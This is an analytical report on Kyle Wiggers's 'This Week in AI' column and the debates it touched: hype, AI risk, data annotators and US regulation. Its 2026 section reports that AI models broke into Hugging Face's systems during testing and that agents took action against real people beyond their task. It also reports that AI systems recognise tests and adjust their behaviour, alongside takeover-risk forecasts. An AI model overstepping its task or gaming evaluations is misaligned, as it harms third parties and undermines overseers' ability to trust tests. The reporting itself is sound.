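# Kyle Wiggers's "This Week in AI" column at TechCrunch

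## What was "This Week in AI", and who wrote it?

"This Week in AI" was a weekly column and newsletter about artificial intelligence that the reporter Kyle Wiggers wrote for TechCrunch, an American technology news site, around 2023 and 2024. It combined a roundup of the week's news with commentary, and its subjects included hype, safety, labor and regulation. TechCrunch mainly covers startups and is free to read. Advertising, sponsorship and events pay for it, according to *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage* (Waugh, 2025). The column's readers were probably mostly people who build, fund or follow technology companies.

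The text of the column was not available for this report. TechCrunch's site refused a request for one of its pages, and searches found no others there. Listings elsewhere give the titles of some editions, but Wiggers's arguments cannot be determined from the titles alone. The dates of the first and last editions remain uncertain.

There is better evidence about the author. Chris Roush, who writes about business journalists at Talking Biz News, published three short notices of Wiggers's job changes. VentureBeat, the technology site where Wiggers worked previously, still carries under his name the columns he wrote for its newsletter, AI Weekly. Those columns show how he worked before TechCrunch hired him, but they are no substitute for his later writing, because the publication was different and the field changed a great deal after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

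### From VentureBeat to TechCrunch

Wiggers graduated from Ohio University and wrote about consumer technology for sites such as XDA Developers and Digital Trends. He also worked as a search-optimization editor at the parenting site Fatherly. He joined VentureBeat as an AI staff writer in about 2018. He later said that he was not especially well versed in AI at the time and found the industry's jargon overwhelming and often contradictory. He still signed his columns "AI Staff Writer" in December 2021, but was using "Senior Staff Writer" by January 2022.

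Wiggers joined TechCrunch as a senior reporter on March 28, 2022, a few days after *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch* (Roush, 2022) announced the move. On March 13, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) reported his promotion from senior enterprise reporter to artificial intelligence editor. That same month, the private equity firm Regent bought TechCrunch from Yahoo, which had owned the site throughout the column's run.

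Wiggers was editor for about three months. On June 6, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) reported that he would leave the following week for a communications job at an unnamed employer. TechCrunch was cutting around ten jobs at the time as it withdrew from Britain and the rest of Europe, but Roush does not connect the departure with the cuts or the sale. None of his three notices mentions "This Week in AI", so they do not show when Wiggers began writing the column or whether it was still running when he became editor.

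### A column on AI in the Ukraine war

The AI Weekly that VentureBeat published in early March 2022, soon after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, is a good example of how Wiggers put a column together. He begins with the week's events, and the first of them have little to do with AI. Destructive software, presumably from Russian intelligence, had compromised hundreds of computers at Ukrainian government agencies. Hackers on the other side had apparently taken down the web pages of Russia's foreign ministry and largest stock exchange.

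Wiggers turns to AI in the second paragraph, citing a Fortune report that Ukraine was using autonomous Turkish-made TB2 drones to drop laser-guided bombs. He adds that Russia's Lancet drone could find its own way to a preselected target and crash into it. He never distinguishes between a drone that steers itself toward a target a person has chosen and a drone that chooses the target itself. The distinction matters because much of the moral objection to such weapons, which he reaches near the end of the column, concerns the choice of target.

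He then turns to propaganda. TikTok's recommendation algorithms were showing millions of people clips of attacks, with doctored video-game scenes and fake livestreams mixed in with real footage. Russian troll farms, organized groups that post under false identities, had used AI to generate faces of people who did not exist. Meta had recently identified one pro-Russian campaign of around 40 fake accounts. Wiggers does not estimate how many people those accounts reached, so readers learn that AI played a part in the information war in both cases, but not much about how large that part was.

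Wiggers is fairly careful to attribute companies' claims to them. He reports that Snorkel AI, which sells a data platform, was offering its services free, and quotes its stated aim to "support federal efforts". He writes that Spaceknow, which analyzes satellite data, "claims" to have detected Russian military activity in the town of Yelna from the previous December onward, including the movement of heavy equipment. This is ordinary good practice in a news column, but attribution does not establish whether a claim is true. Wiggers does not report that anyone had checked Spaceknow's detection, or how often the same method raises false alarms.

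Wiggers reports that supporters and critics disagreed, but he doesn't make clear exactly what they disagreed about. The supporters are "some in the AI community", who point to uses in cyber defense and denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a website offline). He neither names nor quotes any of them. He says the critics think such uses set a harmful precedent, and he quotes Lê Nguyên Hoang, an AI researcher who was helping to build an open-source video recommendation system. But Hoang only calls for finding the vulnerabilities in machine-learning algorithms that had already been weaponized in cyberwarfare, and a supporter of AI in cyber defense could fully agree with that.

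Wiggers notes that NATO had launched an AI strategy the previous October, together with a $1 billion fund for new defense technologies, and that the US Department of Defense planned to invest $874 million in AI-related work that year. He concludes that AI will probably be a fixture of later wars too, and these budgets are better evidence for that forecast than his scattered battlefield examples. He also writes that the investor Kai-Fu Lee "rightly predicted", or so it would seem, that AI would be the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Even with the hedge, that is a large conclusion to draw from the first days of a war.

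Wiggers relies on Aaron Wright for the ethics. Wright had written on the subject for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development platform. He argues, roughly, that people often understand what a weapon does only after someone has used it, and that the members of the Manhattan Project felt justified while building theirs. In his view, whether a person finds AI in war acceptable therefore depends heavily on how optimistic that person already is about AI. A utilitarian may count the lives that precise strikes save, while a virtue ethicist may recoil at machines killing people based on a calculation. Since nobody seems able to keep AI off the battlefield, Wright wants rigorous standards, though he grants that even these would not guarantee ethical use.

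The Pentagon had written some standards of that kind. Its guidelines recommend that contractors model possible harms, deal with the effects of flawed data, plan for audits and confirm that new data does not make a system perform worse. Wiggers questions whether contractors "and, perhaps more importantly, adversaries" will follow such guidelines. His doubt about adversaries hardly needs evidence, since a foreign army has no reason to obey guidance for American suppliers. His doubt about contractors is reasonable as a question, but it does need evidence, and he cites no case of a supplier ignoring the guidance and no review of compliance. He leaves open whether the military advantage of AI outweighs its consequences, and closes by hoping that Ukraine will provide answers with minimal loss of life.

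### The method he described, and other editions

Later that month, in his last AI Weekly for VentureBeat, *Nvidia's commitment to voice AI and a farewell* (2022), Wiggers wrote that he knew far less about the field than the leading figures in industry and academia, so his policy was to seek out experts and present their views with light editing. He saw his job as "to contextualize and rely on, not to pontificate", which he thought belonged on opinion pages. He added that reporting on AI had taught him skepticism, particularly toward corporations whose lobbyists and paid consultants claim to prevent harm while doing the opposite. He said he had lost track of how many ethics boards companies had dissolved or left powerless.

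These two commitments are in tension. Deciding which corporate assurances to believe already requires judgment, and a few lines later Wiggers calls Silicon Valley's techno-optimism "little more than a publicity instrument", a sweeping claim that is pontification by most standards. His editions from the preceding months suggest that he followed his rule against pontificating more closely in the body of a column than in its verdicts.

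The December 3 edition, in VentureBeat (2021), comes closest to the rule. It starts with a paper by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible uses of the technology. Most methods for reducing algorithmic discrimination need data on race, gender or other sensitive attributes, because developers must know who belongs to which group to compare a system's performance across groups. The partnership's researchers argue that collecting such data can itself hurt marginalized people. They say that consent practices are poor, the categories shift over time, and a technical fix can draw attention away from broader questions of governance and politics. They also warn that ignoring group differences does not help, since the data already reflect historical inequities. Wiggers mostly quotes the researchers directly. Near the end, he quotes Reva Schwartz, a scientist at the US National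 Institute of Standards and Technology, who calls it dangerous to presume that a model has no bias. No one in the column defends the collection of demographic data, although Wiggers notes at the outset that most proposals depend on it.

A week or so earlier, he had written about the ethics recommendations that UNESCO's 193 member countries had just approved. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* quotes two UNESCO officials, Audrey Azoulay and Gabriela Ramos, both speaking for their own organization's document. Wiggers himself adds the skepticism, noting that the recommendations are nonbinding and that China had approved them while stating its intent to surveil all public spaces within its borders. He points to contracts from the city of Zhoukou, where officials spent as much on surveillance as on education, and judges that China is unlikely to reverse course.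 This doubt is stronger than the one about Pentagon contractors because he supports it with evidence.

The end of that column is weaker. Wiggers cites a KPMG survey in which over a third of the public in five countries were unwilling to trust AI systems. He calls the result unsurprising given examples of AI bias, from wrongful arrests to sexist recruitment tools. But the survey figure is about distrust in general, and the link to bias is his own explanation. People might distrust AI for many other reasons.

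*The implications of self-driving tractors and coming AI regulations*, which Wiggers wrote for VentureBeat in early January 2022, covers work and regulation, two subjects that also appear among the titles of his TechCrunch column. John Deere had shown a tractor that drives to a field and plows it without instructions. Wiggers acknowledges that such machines could ease a shortage of farm labor, but asks what farmers give up by relying on them. He speculates that Deere might use data from the tractors to develop features and then charge a subscription for them, but he quotes no farmer, economist or company representative in this part. In the second half, he surveys new or proposed rules in China, the European Union, India, Britain and the United States, and warns that countries may pass conflicting laws and that auditors still struggle to examine AI systems. He ends with a Deloitte forecast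 that more AI regulation was coming soon, which he calls "a safe bet."

The oldest of these columns is also the most openly opinionated. In VentureBeat's *Driverless car innovation has sped ahead of regulation*, from about November 2018, Wiggers writes in the first person that the lack of regulation gives him pause, and that the changes in US policy "aren't coming fast enough". He was responding to the news that Waymo had become the first company to get a permit from California for driverless testing. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, wanted Congress to provide a path to deployment, while Senator Dianne Feinstein feared that a bill then stalled in the Senate would loosen safety rules before researchers had time to study the cars. Wiggers quotes both but doesn't address the conflict between them. Passing that bill quickly would have met the complaint about speed but made Feinstein's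 worry worse. The essay is followed by links to eight VentureBeat stories and four from other outlets, most with a one-line summary, so he was already pairing commentary with a news roundup years before "This Week in AI".

By 2022 Wiggers had mostly stopped using the first person in his essays, but the farewell edition shows that relying on others also has risks. Its main item covers Nvidia's software for building speech applications, and in it Wiggers relies on an Nvidia spokesperson, market researchers and industry surveys. One research firm expected the speech recognition market to grow from $8.3 billion in 2021 to $22 billion by 2026. He discusses the ethical problems briefly toward the end, mentioning that fraudsters had cloned a chief executive's voice to set off a wire transfer and that some systems recognized minority users less accurately. He credits Nvidia with prohibiting fraudulent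 and discriminatory uses of its product, but does not ask how the company would enforce the ban. Writing in March 2022, he also repeats a 2019 prediction by the research firm Gartner that a quarter of digital workers would use virtual assistants daily by 2021, without asking whether it had come true.

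## Was the column's skepticism about hype and AI risk justified?

There is almost no independent record of what Wiggers thought about AI hype or AI safety during his years at TechCrunch. Roush's notices cover only Wiggers's jobs. Wiggers's VentureBeat farewell expressed distrust of corporations, but it predates ChatGPT, and the distrust concerned ethics boards, not the chance that AI might escape human control. This is too little evidence to attribute a position on AI risk to him.

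Other critics of the AI industry made two arguments in the same period that can be judged. They argued that reporters repeat companies' claims uncritically, and that talk of human extinction distracts from harm AI already does. The first argument has held up well, but the second has held up less well, mainly because some of its advocates based it on claims about what language models cannot do.

### Did reporters repeat what companies told them?

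Much of the evidence comes from studies that measured how the news media cover AI. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, the director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed this research in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). A 2018 project at his institute had found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. People from industry made up 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia. Researchers in Canada found that reporters there generally treated AI as business news and included very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms.

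These figures show who set the agenda, but a reporter who starts from a product launch can still test the product. A count of how often anyone checked a company's claim would be more useful, but Nielsen cites none. Most of the studies also predate the boom in generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or other material from patterns in their training data. They therefore describe newsrooms' habits before ChatGPT and only suggest how newsrooms covered it.

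The evidence from 2023 onward is more mixed. Nielsen mentions early work on British headlines, which swung between promises to solve social problems and warnings of imminent danger. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis in which just 13% of headlines concerned positive uses. Jack Clark, a former reporter who was head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, told Axios (2024) that the press was doing a pretty good job, and praised the many reporters who looked into power and real harms. Clark was hardly neutral, since those reporters cover Anthropic. By contrast, Nielsen writes that many technologists at private companies complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage.

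Negative headlines do not refute the complaint, because a frightening story can be as credulous as a glowing one. Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on the hype around a technology and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, applies the idea to emotion AI, which supposedly reads people's feelings. The paper argues that critics who attack emotion AI as too powerful in one setting imply that it works, which helps manufacturers sell it in others, such as hiring.

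The answer depends partly on what counts as hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype as any claim about a system's performance or capabilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and blames AI researchers as well as companies for it. On this definition, a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later. A reporter who announced in 2023, without evidence, that AI would soon do original mathematics would have been spreading hype, even though AI now does it. The evidence arrived later, but that doesn't mean skeptics were wrong to ask for it.

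The tech critic Max Read wanted reporters to be more exact as well as more doubtful. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), he objected to the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which usually refers to a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. The term has no accepted, measurable definition, so nobody can say when AGI has arrived, and readers learn little from a headline that it is coming. Read added that the term helps companies raise money. OpenAI had a particular stake in it because its deal with Microsoft let OpenAI end the relationship once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. Read thought a reporter could drop the term and still call the technology powerful.

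Read was answering several prominent journalists who thought the greater danger was underestimating AI. Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote that what was happening was bigger than most people understood. His colleague Ezra Klein said that person after person from the labs and government had told him AGI was about to arrive. This testimony has some value because insiders see systems before the public does, but many of those insiders profit if others believe them.

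AI skeptics do not fit very well into the two camps that Casey Newton, another technology journalist, described in late 2024: people who think AI is "fake and sucks" and people who think it is real and dangerous. Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, relays Benjamin Riley's reply that there are at least nine groups, including one that simply enjoys working out what the systems can and cannot do. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus, Newton's main target, pointed out that he wanted substantive regulation of AI, which would be odd if he thought the technology was fake.

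Asking whether a product works can be part of asking whether it is dangerous. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf argues that reporters covering AI-controlled military drones should ask whether anyone ought to build them, but also how often they fail, because the manufacturer is unlikely to volunteer the figures. Wiggers left a similar question open in his Ukraine column when he repeated a satellite company's claim without an error rate. Newton had a point that some skeptics underrated what was coming, but that is a reason for reporters to test companies' claims more often before printing them.

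### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labor, and the linguist Emily Bender argued for skepticism about extinction warnings in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024). They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care as harms that AI already causes. In 2023, hundreds of industry leaders had signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hanna and Bender think such warnings draw regulators toward imaginary scenarios. As an example, they cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in summer 2023, which they call toothless.

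Part of this argument is that the warnings diverted officials' attention. Hanna and Bender show that officials listened to the warnings, but they don't name any agency that dropped a discrimination case or legislature that shelved a bill as a result. The claim is plausible because officials have limited time, but the essay offers little evidence for it.

Hanna and Bender also write that language models have no understanding of text, let alone an ability to reason, and they call the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy. They complain that OpenAI said GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data while refusing to describe the data. The complaint was fair, since no outsider could check the claim. That is a reason to doubt it, but Hanna and Bender couldn't check it either, so they could not know it was false.

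Gizmodo's *AI's World-Ending Capabilities Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes a cruder version of the same argument. It claims that AI would pose no threat to humanity anytime soon because AI products often failed at even their limited jobs. The failures of one week's products are weak evidence about products several years later.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more careful. It accepts that AI may become far more advanced and may matter as much as electricity did, but disputes how quickly this will happen. It argues that new methods can arrive suddenly but change little until companies build applications and people reorganize their work around them, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the layout, and the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to show. In August 2024, 40% of American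 adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The essay also explains why a test score can mislead. Epic, a medical software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting the diagnosis from the treatment. For similar reasons, GPT-4's high score on the bar exam is weak evidence that it can practice law. The essay also differs from Hanna and Bender in its objection to policies built around superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

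One reply is that both kinds of risk are real. A Brookings article advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on urgent problems, but says they must eventually address existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The two also require different skills, so work on one need not wait for the other. Auditing a hiring tool for racial bias, for example, is different work from testing whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching.

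In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that "eventually" is too late. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, and cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. They think a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, and that with present methods those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds such a system with those methods.

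*AI as Normal Technology* draws the opposite lesson from AlphaZero, a similar game-playing system. AlphaZero learned in hours because it could practice quickly and safely by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many important skills an AI system can practice the way AlphaZero did. Success at Go is weak evidence about skills that a system can only learn slowly in the world, but it might not need many of those skills to become dangerous.

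### How the arguments stand in 2026

AI advanced very quickly in mathematics, and by late 2026 AI systems had written proofs of major open problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. Hanna and Bender's objection about secret training data does not apply to such results. The proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data, because nobody had found one, and a mathematician can check it without knowing how the company trained the model. They also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison is wrong for the systems of 2026, whatever one means by "understanding". Their list of present harms does not depend on the comparison.

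The proofs are weaker evidence against *AI as Normal Technology*, which allows for sudden progress in methods. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) discusses why AI revenue growth was slowing when METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, said that progress had doubled. *AI as Normal Technology* would predict such a lag, although revenue is a crude measure of how much people use a technology.

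The essay is weaker on where the risks come from. It locates them primarily in the deployment of AI rather than its development, which is why slow adoption looks reassuring. But slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers no protection against an accident in a laboratory. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own during safety testing. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added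 live monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concludes that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

Oversight is getting harder too. AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The month before, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognize a test and adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. None of this, including the break-in during a test, shows an AI system trying to seize power. But it is now unreasonable to dismiss loss of control as pure fantasy, as some critics could in early 2024,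 when there was less evidence against them.

Christiano went much further when he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition comes closer to the precision Read asked for than a headline about AGI does, because it describes a situation people could recognize.

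His numbers are harder to assess because they are one expert's judgment, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built in such a race would take over more than 30% of the time. A reader who doubts the 10% may therefore doubt that superintelligence will arrive that soon or that developers would fail to control it.

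Christiano's position is harder to explain for critics who suspect that extinction warnings serve the industry. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, yet he wants AI developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. According to Constantin, he thinks security at the labs is too weak to prevent theft, so if one lab slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that fixing the problem might take six to 12 months. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched could still want the labs to fix their security.

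Christiano admitted that few people share his view on a pause. Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI* describes the problem such disagreement creates for a reporter, who would usually respond by talking to many people. The people who have thought hardest about AI risk give wildly different answers. That is also a problem for Wiggers's policy of relying on experts. Readers of such a column would learn that Christiano says 10% and that others think the danger is imaginary. To learn more, they would need the reporter to separate claims outsiders can check, such as whether intruders reached a lab's code, from forecasts nobody can test yet.

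## What became of the labor and regulation questions it raised?

"This Week in AI" also covered lobbying ("AI heavyweights try to tip the regulatory scales", May 2023), the people who label data for AI systems ("Let us not forget the humble data annotator", 2024) and law ("With Chevron's demise, AI regulation seems dead in the water", July 2024). Only the last title contains a prediction that later events can test. It was wrong about the states, since California and New York both passed laws on the most advanced AI models in 2025. Congress still had not passed a general AI law by late 2026, but there is little sign that the end of Chevron was the reason. Annotators have gained less, because neither state law deals with their pay or conditions.

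### What data annotators do

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label this text, because the model learns by predicting missing words, and the text already contains the answers. This training teaches the model to use language, but not to reliably identify which answers people want.

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes two later stages that depend on human work. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples labeled by annotators so that it learns to tell good responses from bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank responses to a prompt, and developers use the rankings to push the model toward the responses people prefer. Other annotators label images, for example marking pedestrians and cyclists so that a self-driving car can distinguish them. The model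 also learns from any mistakes made at these stages.

Doctors and lawyers do some of this work, but most annotators have more general tasks and much lower pay. According to Privacy International, annotators in the United States might make $10 to $25 an hour, while Kenyans doing the same type of work might make as little as $2. Some Kenyans who worked through the platform Remotasks did not know what their labels were for or that the platform belonged to Scale AI, a large data company. Privacy International is a campaign group that relies heavily on journalists' investigations of bad practice, and typical pay cannot be determined from those cases.

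### Is annotation a bad job?

A survey in Egypt gives a better idea of ordinary earnings. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) draws on 639 complete responses collected in 2024 from workers on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, and on small focus groups held mostly in 2025. About three quarters of the respondents were men, and 60% had a bachelor of science or a technical degree. On average they worked 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned about $59 a month. Three quarters said they depended on this income to pay their bills.

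The report makes the pay look terrible by comparing the $59, earned part-time, with Egypt's full-time minimum wage of about $147 a month. Per hour, respondents earned $1.22, somewhat more than the national average of $1.01. The bigger problem seems to be that work is scarce and irregular. Nearly half of the respondents who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, so a minority of higher earners pulls the average up. Payment can also be slow. One worker described a 39-day hold at Clickworker, then a further wait for the transfer to a bank card.

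The survey has limits that the report does not discuss. Raymond and colleagues recruited people by posting the questionnaire as a task on the two platforms, so they reached only workers who were active there and willing to answer 133 questions. They also count watching videos and liking posts as data work, reasoning that recommendation algorithms learn from such activity, so the earnings are not purely pay for training AI. The report describes hourly rates as "frozen" since 2018, but the earlier figure it cites is $4.43, and a fall from that to $1.22 would be more than 70%. The two figures probably should not be compared, because the older survey covered 75 countries.

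Some annotators have ordinary jobs instead. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of them current or former employees of annotation companies, along with 10 industry experts and 12 people whose AI work relied on annotated data. The jobs came with a fixed salary, equipment, and access to a pension and insurance. Newcomers liked that the work required no experience. Many annotators were proud of their contribution to AI, and 22 of the 25 had been promoted at least once.

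The best argument for annotation work is that it offers educated young people a way into formal employment. India's government praises data labeling as a source of jobs in its national AI strategy, and China has brought the work to poor rural areas. Anyone who wants companies to stop outsourcing it should explain what these people would do instead. Even in Egypt, where the platforms offer no such security, some workers valued earning money from home.

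But the interviews also show why many annotators became disillusioned. They usually worked eight to ten hours a day, sometimes 12, and none received overtime pay. Managers commonly raised a team's daily target once most of the team could meet it. One annotator's target went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Companies hired engineering graduates and tested their programming, but none of the annotators interviewed had to program on the job. More than half had hoped that annotation would lead to a career in AI engineering, but only one had moved into data science, thanks to online courses. According to the industry experts, annotators typically stayed 12 to 18 months.

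Wang and colleagues worked at Google, which trains AI systems, but their findings are unflattering to the industry. Their sample was small, and most of the annotators labeled images for self-driving cars at for-profit companies. They interviewed the annotators by video during the pandemic, when about a third of the annotators had lost a job. Conditions may differ in medical annotation, or at firms that set out to hire disadvantaged people.

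### Would better conditions pay for themselves?

The client rejected the work of one of the Indian annotators, who had labeled grass beside a road without separating dry grass from gravel. The instructions had not asked for that distinction. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested how such vagueness affects accuracy. They asked 307 people to look at 100 photographs of building entrances and decide whether each was accessible to a wheelchair user. One group received detailed rules about steps, curbs and handrails, another received incomplete rules, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus for accuracy in addition to base pay of £4.50.

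Participants with clear rules labeled 85.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.8% under the incomplete rules and 74.9% under the vague standard. The bonus added only about two percentage points, and its effect was statistically significant only among people who had the clear rules. People with both the clear rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7%. Labeling with the clear rules took about 0.4 seconds longer per image than with the vague standard, but more participants found the clear rules very helpful.

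Clear rules had an advantage partly because of how the experiment defined a correct answer. The researchers had labeled the photographs using the same rules they gave the first group. A participant in another group who thought a ramp without a handrail was accessible would be marked wrong without having been told that handrails were required. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that they took the rules from German building codes, and that annotators' personal interpretations are undesirable when judging accessibility. That is reasonable for wheelchair access, but it would be less convincing for a task such as judging whether a joke is offensive.

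The paper argues that developers have an incentive to improve both instructions and pay, but its results support better instructions much more strongly than better pay. A bonus worth two thirds of base pay is a lot to spend for two percentage points of accuracy, and a one-off prize for accuracy is not the same as a higher wage. All the participants were in Europe or North America, so the experiment cannot show how a raise would affect someone in Cairo or Nairobi. The case for paying annotators more therefore has to rest mainly on fairness.

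How long companies will need this kind of work is also unclear. In 2024, the best group was already about as accurate as the best AI models on a similar task. Simple image labeling is therefore an obvious candidate for automation, while work that needs a doctor's judgment may last longer. None of these studies measured demand in 2026, so they don't show whether the "humble data annotator" now has more work or less.

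### How Chevron deference worked

Chevron deference was a rule about who decides what an unclear federal law means. It took its name from a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit for a new "stationary source" of pollution in areas with dirty air, but did not make clear whether a source was a whole factory or each piece of equipment in it. The Environmental Protection Agency chose the whole factory, which let a company add a polluting unit without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court accepted that reading.

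For the next 40 years, judges first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question in the law. If it had, that answer was binding. If the law was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even when they would have read the law differently.

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves the best reading of a law, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency by law, and earlier decisions that relied on Chevron remain in force.

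The change matters for AI because Congress wrote most federal laws before chatbots existed. Suppose an agency decides that an old law on professional advice also covers advice from an AI system. Under Chevron, the agency would win in court if the law was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. Now a company challenging the rule can win by persuading a judge that another reading is better. Agencies therefore have more reason to be cautious about applying old laws to new technology.

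But the ruling affects only federal agencies that interpret federal laws. States can still pass their own AI laws, Congress can still write a detailed one, and companies can still be punished for breaking clear rules. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against misleading claims about AI products, and judges can find that lying to customers is deceptive without relying on Chevron. The ruling can also hurt opponents of regulation. If a federal agency argued that an old law overrides state AI rules, judges would not have to accept that reading just because it was reasonable.

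### Was AI regulation dead in the water?

The first big setback for AI regulation after the July 2024 edition came in California and was unrelated to Chevron. The state legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

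Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, so his objection to regulating models by size was evidently not decisive. The law differs more in what it requires of large developers, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It is now in effect, and the legislature never overrode the veto of SB 1047.

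New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version she and legislators agreed on resembles California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. In return, legislators gave up a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and accepted a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly New York will enforce it.

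These laws refute the claim that AI regulation was dead, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing about risks. A company could publish a poor safety plan and follow it. Someone who counts only the power to block dangerous models as real regulation could still say in late 2026 that the United States had very little.

The federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, but exempted several subjects, including child safety. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump needed the courts or Congress to act. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a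 ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. Colorado, however, had repealed its law banning "algorithmic discrimination" by July 2026, though *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the administration was still singling it out in a new proposal. The repeal shows that state rules can be fragile, but not that the federal order caused it.

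States can also try to regulate AI companies with laws they already have. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They accuse the company of breaking laws against unfair and deceptive business practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The courts have not yet ruled on the accusations.

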